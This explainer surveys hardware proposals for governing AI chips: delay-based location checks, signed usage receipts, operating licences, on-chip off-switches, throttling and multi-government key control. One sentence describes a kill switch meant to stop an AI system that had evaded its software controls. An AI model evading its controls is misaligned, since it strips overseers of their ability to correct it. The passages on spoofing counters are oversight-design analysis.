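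Audits are useful for a data centre with no internet connection, but they are the easiest option to evade. Rehman, a blogger who says she has no legal experience, objects that "periodic" inspections need not be random, so an owner could prepare for them. CNAS's Malaysian case, in which a smuggler fooled the inspectors, supports her. Regular pings would probably have revealed that the chips were gone, even without showing where they went.

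Supporters also see verification as a way to sell more chips. The CAIS Action Fund, a campaign group, argues that without verification, officials must choose between broad restrictions that push buyers towards Chinese chips and wider exports that allow smuggling. In his amendment, Huizenga asks Commerce to consider looser export controls for chips with security mechanisms.

### Nvidia's position and Fleet Intelligence

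The chip industry has opposed the Act. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the Act's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Foster told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia representatives working with him on technical questions reacted with "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's summary of the interview, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request to confirm his account.

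Nvidia's own product is better evidence than a recollection of a private conversation. In December 2025, Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, software for monitoring GPUs across data centres. At the time it would not say whether the software could prevent smuggling, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026). On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require the tool for "neoclouds" (newer cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States. It now describes the tool as a way for customers to verify the identity and location of their products for BIS audits, and says it covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. Nvidia will also continue to inspect customers' sites.

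EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that Fleet Intelligence estimates location from server data and communication delays. If so, a version of delay-based checking already works on a large number of chips, which makes it hard to argue that the method is infeasible. Critics can still fairly call it untested against smugglers, because a tool that works for cooperative customers may fail against an owner who tries to cheat.

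The new requirement applies to overseas neoclouds, but smugglers have often used shell companies and resellers. It would also have Nvidia check on its own customers, the kind of conflict of interest CSET wanted to avoid by having a certified third party run the servers.

Location checks also cannot show who is using a chip. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a GPU in Singapore, which could be running cloud services for an American company or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China. The GPU's timed reply would look the same in either case. The US Commerce Department addresses this separately through new rules on remote access to GPU servers. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that the rules focus on Southeast Asian countries such as Malaysia and Singapore, and that Nvidia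 plans to apply them worldwide.

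## How a chip could report or limit its use

A timed reply can show that a GPU is near Singapore, but a regulator who wants to know what the GPU has been doing needs a record of its work. Usage attestation would produce that record in several steps, and a licensed root of trust covers only one of them:

| Step | What it needs | Who would supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Count the chip's operations | Counters that the owner cannot alter | Chip designer |
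| Record which chips worked together | Links on which chips can identify each other | Chip designer, perhaps with licensed encryption |
| Sign the record | Keys, signing and protected firmware | Licensed root of trust |
| Add up records from many chips | A way to detect gaps and double-counting | Chip designer and regulator |
| Judge the workload | Rules for telling AI training from other work | Chip designer and regulator |

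### Counting one chip's work

Signing is the easiest step, because a root of trust can sign a count the same way it signs a firmware hash. But the signature would be valid even if the count were false, so the report's trustworthiness depends on the counter.

Nvidia's H100 already has counters for operations, memory accesses, power and traffic between chips. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) considers reusing these counters the cheapest way to measure computing but the weakest against a dishonest owner, because they were designed for debugging and can be accessed through firmware interfaces. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) explain that because the owner's software reads the measurements, it could invent figures, or replay figures from an approved job while the chip runs a hidden job.

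A chip designer could connect the counters directly to the root of trust, which would sign the figures before the owner's software could change them. The owner might still tamper with the counters themselves. Synopsys's SRAM PUF would not prevent this, because PUFs of that kind do not protect the rest of the chip (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025, *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*).

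An August 2024 workshop of hardware-security, machine-learning and policy researchers led to a paper on usage reports, limits on connecting chips, location checks and operating licences. For usage reports, the paper proposes taking the measurements inside a secure enclave, an isolated area of the chip whose code and data the rest of the chip cannot read or change. It leaves open what the chip should count and how to make enclaves work across many GPUs at once.

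### Adding up a training run

Suppose a chip can do 10^15 operations a second, and a training run uses 40 per cent of that capacity for 90 days, or 7,776,000 seconds:

10^15 × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 3.1 × 10^21 operations

A 2023 US executive order, revoked in January 2025, required developers to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations. With 40,000 of these chips, the run would total about 1.2 × 10^26 operations, above that threshold. But each chip would report only one forty-thousandth of the total, and its report would look the same if the owner had rented the chip to a series of unrelated customers. A regulator therefore has to know which chips were used to train the same model.

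*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes using signed receipts to track the computing used to train a model. Each AI chip would share a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor, the guarantee processor, which could inspect everything entering and leaving the chip. Whenever the chip passed on an intermediate result, the guarantee processor would attach a receipt for the computing that produced it. A checker could then follow the receipts from the start of training to the finished model.

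The receipts have to show where the work took place, or the checker could count it twice. Suppose chip A does 5 units of work and sends its result to chips B and C, which each do 3 more. If B and C each report a total of 8 that includes A's work, the sum is 16, although the three chips did only 11.

A developer could also submit receipts for a small run and leave out a large one. To prevent this, Petrie and colleagues would require a data centre's receipts to account for its full capacity. In the example, 40,000 chips could in theory have done 3.1 × 10^26 operations in 90 days. The declared run accounts for 1.2 × 10^26, which leaves a theoretical capacity of 1.9 × 10^26, enough for a second run above the threshold. The guarantee processors would therefore also have to prove that the chips were idle or waiting for data. The method would still miss any chips that the regulator did not know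 about.

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) lists what a guarantee processor would need, including robust access to the AI chip's measurements, a reliable clock and a secure random number generator. Synopsys licenses random number generators, and tRoot could protect the keys. But Petrie and colleagues want an open design that rival states could inspect, and suggest extending Caliptra or OpenTitan, which are both open roots of trust.

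### Limiting connections and judging workloads

A regulator could instead check how many chips are connected, because training the largest models currently requires fast links between thousands of them. O'Gara and colleagues describe two designs. In a "fixed set", chips exchange data at high speed only within a group chosen in advance. With an adjustable cap, each chip checks the identity of the others before exchanging data, and a regulator can change how many others each chip may connect to.

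Encrypted links could enforce these limits, because a chip without the right key could not read the data. Synopsys and other IP companies license encryption for chip connections, but the chip designer would still need to control which chips receive keys. O'Gara and colleagues note that the H100 can encrypt traffic to its host processor but would probably need more hardware to encrypt its NVLink connections to other GPUs. They are unsure which equipment should enforce a limit, since a network switch receives information only about the devices directly connected to it.

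Better training methods could weaken any such limit. Ansari reports that start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents at ordinary internet speeds. An owner might also be able to get around the limit by compromising only a few chips and using them to connect groups of chips.

Even an accurate total does not show what kind of work the chips did. Physical measurements can help with this. Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 and distinguished training, inference (running a finished model) and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy. The probe does not depend on the chip's counters or root of trust, but an inspector has to install it and make sure that nobody interferes with it. Power readings are less useful for measuring the amount of computing. On their own, they limit hidden computing only weakly, according to Kimpson,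 Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) sketches another option outside the chip, a gateway that records all of a cluster's network traffic for later checks. It would not find undeclared chips either. Some rules also depend on facts that no measurement can capture. Petrie and colleagues give the example of searching software for security flaws, where the chip does the same computation whether the user means to repair the flaws or exploit them.

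### How an operating licence works

Usage reports leave enforcement to officials, whereas an operating licence makes the chip itself enforce a decision. CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) proposes a hardened security module on every high-performance data-centre AI chip. The module would stop the chip from operating unless it had up-to-date firmware and, where required, a current licence from the manufacturer or a regulator. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design*, works out the steps:

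1. The regulator approves the owner and signs a small file that names one chip, gives the licence a number and sets an allowance, such as 10^15 clock cycles.
2. The chip checks the signature with the regulator's public key, which is part of its firmware. It also checks that the licence names this chip and has a higher number than any licence it has already used.
3. The chip records the number and starts work, subtracting each clock cycle from the allowance.
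4. The owner requests further licences and can load several in advance. For a data centre with no internet connection, the owner could email the chips' identification numbers to the regulator.
5. If the allowance reaches zero and there is no new licence, the chip stops computing.

A chip running at 1.5 billion cycles a second would take just under eight days to use 10^15 cycles. The scheme relies on expiry because the owner controls what reaches the chip and could block a command to stop.

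The chip needs a permanent record of used licences, or the owner could load the same one again. Petrie suggests using spare fuses, but a chip may have only tens or hundreds of them. If each licence used one fuse, 100 fuses would be enough for a little over two years of eight-day licences. Longer licences would save fuses but let a smuggled chip run for longer. The designer of a new chip could add more one-time programmable memory, which Synopsys licenses.

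Owners could also stockpile licences in case the regulator later refused to issue more. Petrie proposes that the regulator issue new licences only after receiving a signed report that the chip has used its earlier ones. A licensed root of trust could sign that report, but the designer would still have to build the meter and the circuit that stops the chip.

Intel On Demand already uses this kind of licensing, requiring customers to buy licences to unlock some chip functions. This is good evidence that the basic method works, but weaker evidence that it would withstand smugglers, who have more to gain from breaking it than Intel's customers do. O'Gara and colleagues call research on licensing AI chips "nascent" and ask how regulators could check licences across hundreds of thousands of chips.

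### Firmware or new silicon

Firmware would be the quickest route. Petrie estimated in 2024 that developers could produce a proof of concept in three months and a more robust version in six, and that existing chips could support licensing within a year. Public documents suggested that the H100 already had the essential security features. CNAS also proposed starting with firmware, particularly for exports to places with a high risk of smuggling.

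Owners would have to install the update on chips already sold. Petrie suggests making installation a condition of the warranty or of future purchases, but neither would matter much to a smuggler who never meant to deal with the manufacturer again. Firmware can also fail on many chips at once, because owners can keep using a flawed version on any chip they have not yet updated.

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes spreading thousands of small security blocks across the chip, each controlling a simple but essential function, such as addition or routing data. When the power comes on, each block has a usage allowance of zero and generates a nonce, a number used only once. An authority signs a licence for that nonce. If the signature is valid, the block receives an allowance and lets its part of the chip work until the allowance runs out. To defeat the design, an attacker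 would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them.

Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would add at most 400 million, or 0.5 per cent of the H100's 80 billion. The main version stores only the authority's public key, so it contains no secret for an attacker to extract and does not need a PUF. Petrie notes that chip designers routinely add blocks from other companies. An IP company could therefore license the block to a chip designer, who would have to decide which functions it controlled and check that no calculation could bypass it.

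In a Princeton undergraduate thesis, *Hardware-Enforced AI Kill-Switch via Trusted Monitor*, Forzani (2026) tested parts of a kill switch by adding it to the circuit descriptions of two GPUs, TinyGPU and VortexGPU. The switch took up less than one part per million of a GPU's area and needed about 1,376 clock cycles to authenticate a command. Forzani designed it to stop an AI system that had evaded its software controls. It would work less well against a smuggler, because it depends on a command that the chip's owner could block.

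*Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (Ma, Forzani and colleagues, 2026) examines ways to slow a chip instead of stopping it. In simulations of an Nvidia A100, restricting the chip's use of its own memory cut performance by up to 80 per cent and required fewer than about 10,000 added flip-flops (circuits that each store one bit). Shrinking one cache, a store of fast memory, greatly slowed how the chip processed a prompt but barely affected how fast it wrote a reply. Delaying access to the same cache mainly slowed the reply. A regulator would therefore need both restrictions to slow a chatbot reliably. The tests covered inference, so they do not show how much either restriction would slow training.

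These results suggest that the circuits can be small, but the tests were of designs, not of manufactured AI chips under attack. In April 2026, Ansari rated both on-chip metering and built-in off-switches as "requires R&D", meaning they are technically plausible but lack working prototypes. The guarantee processor is a little further along. *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?* reports a successful demonstration of an early prototype in November 2024, when related projects received about $4 million.

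### Who could switch the chips off

A government that can refuse licences could use that power for reasons unrelated to AI safety, for example to pressure another country in a trade dispute. Ansari considers this political objection more serious than the technical ones and expects many states to reject such a power.

One reply is to share the power. Petrie and colleagues suggest that licences could require signatures from all or most of a group of governments, or from any one of them. The choice matters a great deal. Suppose five governments hold keys:

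- If a licence needs all five signatures, any one government can stop the chips by refusing to sign.
- If it needs three, three governments have to refuse.
- If it needs only one, all five have to refuse, but a thief who steals a single key can issue licences.

Requiring more signatures protects better against theft but makes it easier for one government to shut chips down. Ansari rates multi-party control of training runs as "speculative", with no prototype and no agreement on who should sign or what happens if one party doesn't respond.

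Petrie and colleagues also describe less restrictive designs. A chip without a licence could still run a basic set of safe tasks, or the hardware could verify claims without enforcing anything. Verification alone would give governments no new power to stop a chip, but smuggled chips would remain usable.

Licensing also makes the signing keys a target. Someone who stole the keys for Petrie's off-switch could authorise any chip, and someone who destroyed every copy could disable the chips permanently. Petrie recommends backups in several places, different keys for different batches of chips, and licences that last long enough to survive a network failure. A flaw in the security blocks could also stop legitimate users from running their chips, and nobody could correct the circuit in chips already made.

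Companies and armed forces may object that usage reports would reveal their secrets. To address this, Petrie and colleagues propose that the hardware combine detailed receipts into a single statement, such as "this model used fewer than 10^26 operations". O'Gara and colleagues argue that monitoring should cover only the highest-risk hardware, and warn that even the fear of leaks could push developers to race harder. They cite the Clipper chip, which the US National Security Agency developed in the 1990s with a backdoor to let government agencies access voice messages. Concerns about privacy and security weaknesses kept it from wide use.

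CNAS (2024) makes a more favourable comparison, to Apple's Secure Enclave, which accepts only legitimate firmware and helps deter theft. But those protections directly benefit the iPhone's owner, whereas a data-centre owner gains little from a licence that someone else can withhold.

Foreign customers might therefore choose other chips. CNAS proposes that the US government offer chip companies better access to export markets if they add the required security features. This could attract buyers who otherwise could not get American chips. Buyers who can already get them without an operating licence would be worse off and have a new reason to buy other chips.

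### How soon new hardware could make a difference

CNAS estimated that leading firms would need 18 months to four years to develop adequately secure hardware, and Ansari cites an estimate of four more years for it to become widespread. If work began in December 2026, the hardware would become widespread between mid-2032 and late 2034. Until then, as *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) points out, much of the world's computing power would remain outside any such scheme.

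Older chips would gradually matter less. O'Gara and colleagues assume that AI chips last about three years or that a new generation arrives every two. But they warn that companies are producing growing numbers of chips without these mechanisms, so they favour methods that work on existing hardware.

A new licensed block cannot be added to chips already in data centres, and if it misses one chip generation, the next may be about two years away. A chip company that already uses a programmable root of trust, such as tRoot Fx, could add signed usage reports sooner through firmware, if the chip has suitable counters and a protected way to read them.
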